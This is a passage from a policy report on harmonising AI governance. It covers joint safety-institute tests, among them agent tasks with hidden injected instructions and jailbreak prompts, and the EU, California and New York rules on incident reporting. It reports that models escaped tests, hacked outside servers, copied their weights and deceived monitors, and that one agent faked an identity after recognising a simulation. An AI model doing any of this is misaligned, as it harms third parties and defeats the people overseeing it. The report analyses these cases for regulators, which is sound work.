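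Defenders can point out that independent judges corrected the Commission twice, and that the General Court may have declined to do so a third time because the American safeguards had improved. Judicial review is a check, but it depends on someone bringing a case, and it is slow. Schrems waited over two years for the first judgment and seven for the second. Meanwhile, data that should have been better protected kept flowing to the United States. If a state wrongly trusted another's tests of a dangerous AI model, a correction after seven years would come too late.

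When the correction comes, it is sudden. The 2020 judgment ended Privacy Shield on the day the Court delivered it, and companies waited almost three years for a replacement. The current Framework's more than 3,700 participants could lose their legal basis for transfers in the same way. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, calls the Framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

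Officials reply that companies have other legal routes, above all standard contractual clauses, contract terms that the Commission has approved in advance. The Court upheld these clauses in 2020, but required exporters to check that the foreign country's law allows the recipient to honour them. Because a contract cannot bind an intelligence agency, this fallback is weakest where a country has lost its adequacy status over government surveillance. Facebook was relying on such clauses when it received its €1.2 billion fine.

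The risk of sudden collapse also encourages officials to be lenient, since none of them wants to cause it. An AI agreement could make withdrawal less disruptive by allowing it to happen in stages. A state that lost confidence in another's regulator might immediately stop accepting that regulator's approvals of new models, but give users of older models several months to switch. It would still need the power to block a model immediately if there were evidence of serious danger.

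### What an AI version would need

States would first need an agreed measure of protection. The Commission can assess whether a foreign data protection law is equivalent because it can compare that law with a long EU statute and decades of judgments. Governments have no such standard for frontier AI, and different tests can give very different results, as the two biology experiments showed. They would have to agree on what counts as dangerous help, and then compare how often each regulator catches a model that gives it.

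They would also have to decide how large a difference they could accept. Suppose two regulators each catch 90% of models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous, and their governments want evidence that one is not more than five percentage points worse than the other. With a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a regulator that is five points worse, and an 80% chance of recognising two that are equally good, each would have to test about 445 models:

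Models per regulator = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 445

With a margin of ten points, each would need about 111 models. Even that many would be a lot to prepare, so governments would probably have to combine a small number of trials with judgements about staff, powers and procedures, and they could make those judgements leniently for political reasons.

Independence would be difficult to agree on as well. If an AI agreement required a regulator that the head of government cannot dismiss, *Trump v. Slaughter* might prevent the United States from providing a federal one. Under the Schrems test, it could instead offer outside auditors, published test results or a right to challenge approvals in court. Other governments would then have to decide whether these work as well as an independent regulator. They would need access to the regulator's records to do so, since written assurances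 were not enough for Privacy Shield.

Even a sound finding of equivalence would protect states less well in AI than in data protection. If the Commission distrusts a country, it can keep data in Europe by stopping companies from sending it there. A government that kept a distrusted state's AI models off its own market would still face the weakest-link problem, because those models could cause harm across borders.

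## Is AI testing mature enough to standardise? The safety institutes' joint tests

Governments can share a test, or accept one another's tests, only if a model gets much the same result whoever tests it. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from three joint exercises in which the AI safety institutes tested the same models. The institutes were mainly studying how to test, and the models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are evidence about testing methods and a poor guide to how today's models behave.

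### The Network and its new name

Ten institutes and government offices founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on a statement from a summit in Seoul that May. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

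The international network of AI safety institutes changed its name after its members met in San Diego in December 2025. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) pointed out that the new name omits "safety". According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator. Governments that disagree about regulation can probably agree more easily on measurement, but measuring does not oblige them to act on the results.

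### The first two exercises

The AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot joint test in November 2024. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one of these in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. If a common protocol let each state choose the test language, the same model could therefore get very different scores.

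The second exercise, in February 2025, was mostly about languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Another language model graded the answers, and people then checked its grades.

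Safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, generally by no more than 10–15%. They worked worst against jailbreaking and best against intellectual property violations. The exercise also had a cybersecurity strand, which Britain led, and France supplied its own benchmark for it.

The problems with grading matter more for standardisation. In Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili and some other languages, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi they avoided blunt refusals, which can make a refusal harder to recognise. Human graders occasionally changed their minds on seeing the same prompt again, and the institutes had to add a "not applicable" category for cases that fitted neither grade.

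Adan and colleagues note that the automated judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was 15.0% for Telugu, for which models have relatively little training text, but it was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, so more training data alone would probably not solve the problem.

Vij and colleagues also warn that literal translation is not enough. An English name left in a Korean prompt makes the text partly English, which weakens it as a test of Korean. If translators replace the name and setting with local ones, the prompt becomes more realistic but is no longer quite the same test. Even under a uniform written protocol, the test therefore depends on how each country's translators handle that choice.

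### Testing agents

The institutes' third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. The United States did not take part. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

In the first strand, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and file readers. There were three kinds of task. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In the second, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In the third, the request was harmless but easy to carry out unsafely, for example because two contacts had the same name.

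An agent passed the first kind of task only if it refused outright. To pass the other two, it had to avoid the harm without refusing the user's legitimate request. The table shows the results from one run per model in each language.

| | Lowest language | Highest language | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (larger, closed weights): tasks passed | 33% | 57% | 46% |
| Model B (smaller, open weights): tasks passed | 14% | 35% | 23% |
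| Judge C (large, closed weights): disagreement with people | 15% | 36% | – |
| Judge D (smaller, open weights): disagreement with people | 23% | 41% | – |

The two judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter, so no single correction would fix their scores in every language.

The pass rate in this exercise measured competence as well as safety. An agent that failed a harmless task because it could not use the tool properly got the same grade as one that leaked a password. In English, agents were unable to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Incompetence could also raise a score. Model B did eight points better in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information, which the Canadian analysts attributed to its difficulty following hidden instructions written in Farsi.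 They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

The average also hid differences between risks. In French, Model A passed 44% of the fraud tasks and 57% of the leak tasks, while Model B passed 45% and 24%. Regulators might therefore allow one model and block the other under a rule about leaks, even though the two would be treated alike under a rule about fraud. The French analysts found a single overall pass rate extremely difficult to interpret and wanted a separate rate for each kind of task.

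Even Model A's English score is given as 57.1% in the chapter on Farsi and 60% in the chapter on French. A small difference in which tasks are counted could produce such a gap. For example, 89 passes out of 156 tasks is 57.1%, but leaving out eight tasks that analysts could not grade would raise the score to 60.1%. A common standard would have to specify which tasks count towards the score, as well as which test to use.

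### What counts as malicious

Graders did not always agree on whether a task was harmful. Seah and colleagues give the examples of unblocking a website and sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. An agent that sends the data passes if the request is classed as harmless but fails if it is classed as malicious, and an agent that refuses gets the opposite grade.

Some of these disputes are more about law and custom than about testing. Privacy law may allow a transfer of medical data in one country and forbid it in another. Supporters of national discretion therefore have a stronger argument here than they do for tests of whether a model will help with biological weapons. Countries could share the tasks and each decide which ones are harmful, but they could not then compare overall pass rates.

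Other disagreements were plain mistakes. One judge classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Another noted that an agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal". Some disagreements were differences of interpretation. For example, when an agent began a malicious task but stopped to ask the user for more details, people failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it had not finished.

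France tried to remove one source of error by rewriting the judge's instructions. Originally, the judge had to identify the type of task before grading the agent. The institutes already knew each task's type, so France removed that step. It also added a question about whether any tools had failed, to distinguish an agent that refused to commit fraud from one that tried and was stopped by a broken tool.

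The French version should prevent mistakes like the one about the stolen accounts if people have classified the tasks correctly. France ran it on a different model as a proof of concept, so the trial doesn't show how much it would have reduced disagreement in the main exercise. Still, the trial shows that two institutes with the same tasks could reasonably write different instructions for their judges.

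### A pass mark of 50%

Suppose a treaty allowed companies to release an agent only if it passed at least half the tasks in a test like this one. With 156 tasks, a model whose true pass rate was 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about eight points either way:

Margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 156) = 0.078

The model's score could easily be anywhere from 42% to 58%. The next table shows how often models of different quality would get at least 78 of the 156 tasks right.

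| True pass rate | Chance of meeting the 50% rule |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1% |
| 45% | 12% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 55% | 91% |
| 60% | Over 99% |

The test would distinguish a model with a true rate of 40% from one with a true rate of 60% quite reliably. But about one in eight models with a true rate of 45% would pass, and about one in eleven with a true rate of 55% would fail. To cut the margin of error to two points, testers would need about 2,400 tasks in every language, more than 15 times as many, and native speakers would have to translate or check them all.

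The choice of language could also decide the result. Model A passed 57.1% of the tasks in English, 51% in French, 48% in Hindi and 47.4% in Farsi. With a pass mark of 50%, for example, Singapore, which analysed the Hindi results, would have had to block a model that France could release, although the gap between the Hindi and French scores is well within the margin of error.

These margins include the uncertainty from treating the tasks as a random sample of the situations an agent might meet. A treaty could avoid that uncertainty by making the score on these exact 156 tasks the legal standard, leaving only the variation between runs. But developers could prepare their models for those tasks, which would make a good score weaker evidence of safe behaviour elsewhere.

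The judge's errors add to this. Suppose human graders would pass the model on 70 of the 156 tasks, or 45%, and the judge disagrees with them on 31 tasks, or 20%. If the judge wrongly passes 23 tasks and wrongly fails eight, it will record 85 passes, or 54%, and a model that should have failed will meet the rule. A disagreement rate of 20% is towards the low end of what the institutes found.

A pass mark could still help flag models that need closer testing. Testers could clear only models that score far above it, and examine borderline ones with more tasks and human graders. Governments would first have to agree on who bears the burden when results are uncertain, as they would after the inconclusive laboratory trial on biology novices.

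### The cybersecurity tests

The cybersecurity strand produced more encouraging results for standardisation. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They tested two openly available models, E and F, on 79 hacking puzzles from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. The models normally had ten attempts at each puzzle. The institutes then changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results.

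Most of the test settings mattered little. In Seah and colleagues' main statistical analysis, changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect on success. Models solved almost no additional puzzles when the limit on the text they could process per puzzle was doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words). The choice of benchmark made by far the biggest difference. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 57% and 8%. If states shared a benchmark, they might be able to let each tester choose some of the other settings.

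Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, hurt one model's performance and barely affected the other's. The detailed results identify the affected model as E, but the summary of key findings identifies it as F. Even a report by experts from eight countries and the EU can contain such a slip, so the later guidance is right to ask testers to record their settings and keep full logs.

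The findings may not hold for better models. The two models the institutes tested wasted much of their token allowance. Model F often gave up early, and Model E repeated plans that had already failed. A more capable agent could make better use of extra tokens, so if a treaty fixed the limit at 2.5 million, tests might underestimate what that agent can do.

Models E and F each solved about half the Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others (49% and 57% respectively). A rule must therefore specify how many attempts a model gets and whether it is judged on a single success or on its average. A criminal may need only one success, whereas a company that wants a reliable assistant cares about the average. A model with a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

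Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. In one puzzle the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent could not download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. The models could still have solved these puzzles in other ways, so the faults did not cause every failure. But if a protocol contained such a fault, every state that followed it would underestimate the same danger.

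### What the institutes now agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points on which its members agreed, which are listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, testers should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. The American institute also announced the list, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so the United States was still involved in the Network after missing the third exercise.

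Members had not agreed on how flexible report templates should be, what information testers should keep secret, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it. The template question, which even specialists who wanted to cooperate could not settle, is a small version of the argument between uniform requirements and national discretion.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is mainly for independent testers who use existing benchmarks with automatic grading. It does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, trials of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, or how to interpret results. The missing tests are among those that a rule on biological weapons would need most, and interpretation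 is the step that turns a score into a decision.

Within that scope, the guidance offers a sensible compromise between common and national methods. Testers who compare models should always use the same grading criteria and graders. If they want to find out the most a model can do, they may adapt the prompts and settings to each model, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. States could similarly share grading criteria and let their institutes work out how best to draw out each model's abilities.

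With that freedom, a careless institute could try one poor prompt and report that the model was harmless. In its guidance, the Network asks testers to record what they tried and why they chose the final version. It also asks them to adjust prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another, and suggests reserving 20–30% of the questions for the final score. With 156 tasks, that would leave only 31 to 47 for scoring, and the margin of error on a 50% pass rate would grow from eight percentage points to between 14 and 18. Larger test sets would solve this, but they cost more to write, translate and run.

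Further guidance will concentrate on agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). So far, the Network's members can agree on how to run and report the tests that are easiest to automate. They have not published a common test for a dangerous capability or a score that should stop a release.

### Who runs the tests

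A common test might help countries with few experts, but it might also give the countries that run it power over the rest. Adan and colleagues, from Oxford, the University of the Witwatersrand and the Centre for AI Security and Access, examined this in 2026. They coded what each of the ten institutes did in each exercise, which gave 29 records because the United States missed one exercise. They distinguished authority over a test's design from control of the computers and model access needed to run it.

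| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

The lead institutes ran the models in every exercise. Kenya's contribution grew from grading and analysing answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and tools for them. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the framework for scoring them. Kenya could add tasks about risks that mattered at home, but there is no record that it could run the tests itself or change the scoring.

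Money does not fully explain the pattern, since Canada is rich and has no documented runs either. Canada and Kenya may have chosen to specialise in languages, and the reports may describe the leaders' work in more detail. The sources also disagree in places. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a leader of the third exercise, but Adan and colleagues record it as a contributor that did not run models. The table is good evidence of what the institutes published about their roles, but weaker evidence of why they divided the work that way.

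Having one team run the main test kept the settings consistent and saved nine institutes from repeating the same work. But this division of authority risks leaving the people most likely to notice a mistake with the least power to correct it. Automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Network has no Indian member, and its only African member neither ran the judges nor controlled their instructions. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division caused the errors.

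Letting Kenya choose its own tests would not help much unless it could also run them. Singapore's testing platform is available to everyone, and the institutes published their datasets for the second exercise on it, so others can rerun those tests on downloadable models, but on closed models only if the developer lets them. Adan and colleagues want every participant in joint tests to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

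A treaty could likewise require that several states be able to repeat any test result, including states that do not host the developer, though each state need not run every test. Australia and Japan did some of this in the second exercise, when they reran tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese with slightly different computing arrangements. Maintaining this ability in several states would cost more than relying on one lead institute, but without it the other states would have to accept that institute's results without checking them.

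### Models that recognise a test

A fixed protocol becomes less reliable if models can tell that they are being tested. In the English runs of the third exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least two cases for Model A and five for Model B in which the model seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation. One agent created a fake identity, applied for a US social security number with it, and then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

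That agent behaved badly, perhaps because it had inferred that nobody could be harmed, but another model might behave unusually well in order to pass. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model always looks safer when it recognises a test, or correct for recognition by taking a few points off every score. According to the Network's guidance, a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and measuring such unspoken awareness is an open research problem.

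Some of the simulated tools in the third exercise did not work like the real ones. A search tool modelled on the software site GitHub, for instance, rejected a common search command. More realistic tools would remove such clues that the agent is being tested, but realism has limits, because testers cannot let an agent commit real fraud to see whether it will.

Publishing the protocol makes the problem worse, because public tasks can end up in a model's training data, and the model may learn the answers or what the test typically looks like. The Network's guidance recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. But the members also agreed in February that other people should be able to repeat their evaluations, which is hard when the questions are secret. Canada's institute has proposed being open about a test's purpose and methods while keeping sensitive details secret,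 such as datasets on chemical or biological weapons.

States could apply that idea by publishing the grading criteria, the number of attempts and the format of the report, while drawing new tasks for each test from a secret pool. Each institute could then run a slightly different test under the same rules. States would have to try out the tasks beforehand to make sure no set was much easier than another. They would also have to decide who keeps the pool. An institute in a country with frontier developers might have the most expertise, but other governments would have to trust it not to give the tasks to that country's companies.

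## What happens when national rules for the same duty differ? AI incident reporting

Tests miss some dangers, so several governments also require developers to report serious failures. The EU, California and New York have each written such a rule for frontier models. The three rules have the same purpose, but a developer whose model breaks into another company's servers would probably have to report it to the EU and not to California or New York.

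### Three versions of one duty

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the voluntary guide to compliance, sets deadlines that depend on the harm. Companies that have signed it have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

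California's SB 53 followed in September 2025. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, then replaced most of the text with wording closer to California's. The governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The table compares the EU rules with the two American laws, as set out in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

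| | EU | California, as enacted | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which the rule applies | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
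| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| First report | Seven items, including the victims, the chain of events and the response | Four items: date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same four items |
| Later reports | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report with a root-cause analysis | Optional | Optional |
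| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

New York's shorter deadline was the product of a bargain. The governor had proposed California's 15 days, and City & State New York (2025) reported that legislators won back the 72 hours, along with the duty to report on a reasonable belief. They did not win a different definition. Both states require a report of a "critical safety incident", and they define it in the same words. It covers four things:

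- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

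### A break-in that hurts nobody

Suppose a San Francisco company with an office in New York sells its models in Europe and has signed the Code. It is testing a new model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on hacking puzzles. The model escapes the test environment, breaks into the servers of a Belgian software firm and reads customer records. The company finds out on Monday 1 March 2027. Nobody is injured, and the repairs cost €2 million.

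Under the Code, this looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that expressly includes cyberattacks. The company would have to send the AI Office a first report by 6 March. If it filed that day and resolved the problem on 20 April, it would also have to send an update by 3 April and a final report by 19 June.

The company's lawyers could still argue over whether it must report. The Code gives priority to the AI Act's own definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It does not list cybersecurity breaches as such. The Act also generally excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. But the EU AI Act's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the law, refers to incidents that a model's "development or use" causes, and the Code covers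 the whole life of a model. Exposing customer records may also violate data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered, so a cautious company would report.

The company would not have to report the incident in California or New York. The model broke into someone else's servers, not the store that holds its own weights. Nobody was injured, and the €2 million in damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. On the natural reading of both laws, even a break-in that did $900 million of damage would not be reportable. The incident could be reportable only if the model had also deceived its own developer.

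Small changes to the facts change the answers:

| What happened | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model broke into the firm's servers | Probably, within 5 days | No | No |
| It also copied its own weights onto them | Probably, within 5 days | No | No |
| The break-in disabled hospital equipment and injured a patient | Yes, within 5 days, or 2 if the disruption was serious and irreversible | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 72 hours |
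| The model attacked nobody but deceived its developer's monitors during everyday internal use | Probably not | Yes, if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, within 15 days | Yes, on the same condition, within 72 hours |

The case in the second row is the most worrying, because a copy of the model is then outside its developer's control. A law that requires a report only after an injury gives the authorities no chance to prevent that injury. The EU also has a gap, shown in the last row. The Code's four categories all depend on some harm or breach, and a model that merely deceives its developer may cause neither. The Code defines a "near miss", but calls for data on near misses only as part of a report on an actual serious incident.

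### The Hugging Face hack

The first row of that table is close to a real case. When OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's law was not yet in force, and it would have led to the same result because it uses the same definition. The European duty existed, but the Commission could not yet enforce it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to announce it.

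In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI had once opposed the law. The proposal would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information.

That wording would cover the Belgian break-in. It would miss an agent that wiped a stranger's servers without reading anything confidential, and perhaps one that copied its weights to a computer it had rented. It might also cover failed attempts, depending on how a court read the word "could". Three legislatures working separately would probably settle these questions in three different ways.

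In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). California sued OpenAI in November. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the attorney general blamed poor security practices and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state was suing over a hack that had not been serious enough to require a four-line form under its AI safety law.

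### Which differences matter

A company can copy most of the information required on the American forms from its European report, so it matters little that one report goes to an emergency office and another to a financial regulator. The company would need to add only why the incident qualifies under state law and whether it involved internal use, which would take perhaps an hour.

The lack of any follow-up duty matters more. Developers don't have to state the cause of an incident on either American form, so a regulator could receive a complete report and still have nothing to share that would help other developers avoid the same mistake. New York can fix this without new legislation, because its office may require further information after an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts this rulemaking power with California's approach, where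 officials recommend updated definitions to the legislature.

Reporting deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. In the case of the injured patient, suppose the developer has good evidence of its model's role on 1 March but no proof until 22 March. The report would be due by 4 March in New York and by 6 March at the latest in the EU. California allows 15 days from discovery. If discovery means certainty, as City & State New York understood it, the California report would be due on 6 April, 33 days after New York's. That delay matters if other companies' models have the same fault.

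The differences in definition cause the most harm because they determine whether anyone outside the company hears about an incident. Compute thresholds also determine this. The European rule covers a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but both American rules exclude it, regardless of what it does.

An incident report filed in one country also might not reach regulators in another. California may pass reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but its law does not mention foreign regulators. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough that it might include foreign ones. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements. None of the three rules requires a regulator to warn another country. They also don't require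 the developer to tell the victim, although ordinary data-breach laws sometimes do.

Lee (2026) mentions in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. A developer in San Francisco would not have to report a harmless intrusion like that to California, and if it did so anyway, California's law provides no direct way to send the report to the Australian government.

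### Clauses that accept another government's rules

Both American laws contain an equivalence clause. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. If the developer breaks that rule, it also breaks California law, and the state can punish it. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops being equivalent.

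New York's clause is nearly identical to California's but also requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports at the same time as they file them. California has no such requirement, so its officials could fail to learn about incidents involving companies based there. Any international version should include New York's requirement.

Neither state's clause extends to the other state or to the EU, and the present definitions would make extending them hard. By California's test, the EU Code is stricter on break-ins and stolen weights but looser on deception, and it has no 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. If California and the EU accepted each other's rules in full, a developer could choose whichever regime did not require it to report its incident. It would be safer for them to accept each other's paperwork, with each keeping its own list of reportable incidents and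 a company that had to report to both sending one document.

### A common definition and format

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has done the most work on shared terms. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) distinguishes an AI incident, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, from an AI hazard, in which it could plausibly lead to harm. The Belgian break-in and the copied weights would both be at least hazards. Requiring reports of serious hazards would close the largest gap in the American laws.

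The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets 29 common criteria for describing an incident and leaves each country to decide how to respond, including through enforcement. The framework is not binding, but the European Commission (2025) said in draft guidance from September 2025 that the AI Act's incident monitoring seeks to align with it "wherever possible". That guidance covers high-risk systems, such as hiring software, but not the separate duty on general-purpose models.

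Two American researchers, Dixon and Frase (2025), propose a similar design in *AI Incidents*. They want a federated system in which separate bodies collect reports with standard contents, and in which voluntary reports and reports from citizens supplement mandatory ones. Singapore's government also favours common ground. Lee quotes its senior minister of state, Tan Kiat How, as saying that countries should agree on incident reporting and information sharing without having to "regulate AI in the same way". This is a diplomatic aim and puts no duty on developers.

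The best argument for common reports is that a pattern may be visible only to someone who can see all of them. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. If each company had reported only to a different government, the three regulators could each have concluded that the breakout was one firm's mistake. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists other uses for the information, including judging whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurance. Both require incident counts, and California's can't be meaningfully added to Europe's while the two count different things.

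National enforcement seems acceptable here, since governments could share the same facts and still impose different fines, but it has limits. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for failing to report only if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't. A developer might well take more care over its European reports than its Californian ones, so an agreement would need to let California see the European version.

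### Too many reports, and too much in them

A wider definition could produce more reports than regulators can review. Suppose ten developers each run 1,000 tests of agents a month, and in 1% of them the agent tries to leave the test environment. If every attempt were reportable, the regulator would receive 1,200 reports a year. Five reviewers who each worked 220 days a year and spent two days on a report could read 550. If only attempts that reached somebody else's computers were reportable, and one in 100 did, there would be 12 reports a year. These figures are invented, but they suggest requiring a report at the first unauthorised contact with an outsider's systems, or the first loss of the model's weights, whether or not anyone suffers harm. Developers could send counts of the lesser cases every few months.

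Companies also worry about their secrets, because a good root-cause analysis contains many of them. It may include the exact inputs that led a model to misbehave, which would help a rival and possibly an attacker. Both American laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that even the version California's legislators see may omit whatever a company calls a trade secret. From 2027 California will publish yearly figures without names, but outsiders will learn almost nothing from them if there are only two or three incidents a year. A common format could divide each report into two parts. Regulators would routinely exchange the first, which would give the date, type of incident, kind of victim and failed safeguard. They would release the second, containing the technical detail, only to a government that needed it to stop a continuing danger.

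National security is harder to protect by redaction. A report on a successful intrusion may describe a weakness that other agents could still exploit, and the federal government is unlikely to want California to send it abroad. California's officials must "strongly consider" national security before passing a report even to the federal government. Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude the federal government's lawful activities, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A serious accident with a military model might therefore never appear in either state's system. An international agreement would probably have to accept a similar exception and could at most ask governments to warn one another when such an accident threatened to spread.

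Finally, a company may hesitate to write down what went wrong if a prosecutor will read it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm doubts this will hold in practice. California's lawsuit will not reassure companies, because it followed an incident that OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. Complete immunity would go too far, because a reckless developer could then escape punishment by reporting promptly. States could instead agree to reduce fines for timely reports and bar the use of the report itself as proof of fault, while still allowing prosecutors to prove the same facts from the company's logs.

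## Which design will governments accept?

Treaty researchers describe a trade-off between depth (how much a treaty makes its members change) and participation (how many states join). A rule that requires every country to use the same test usually demands more change than a broad goal, so fewer governments may accept the rule.

### Compliance and depth

States obey most of their treaties most of the time. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the time it takes to make changes. They thought help and discussion would usually work better than punishment.

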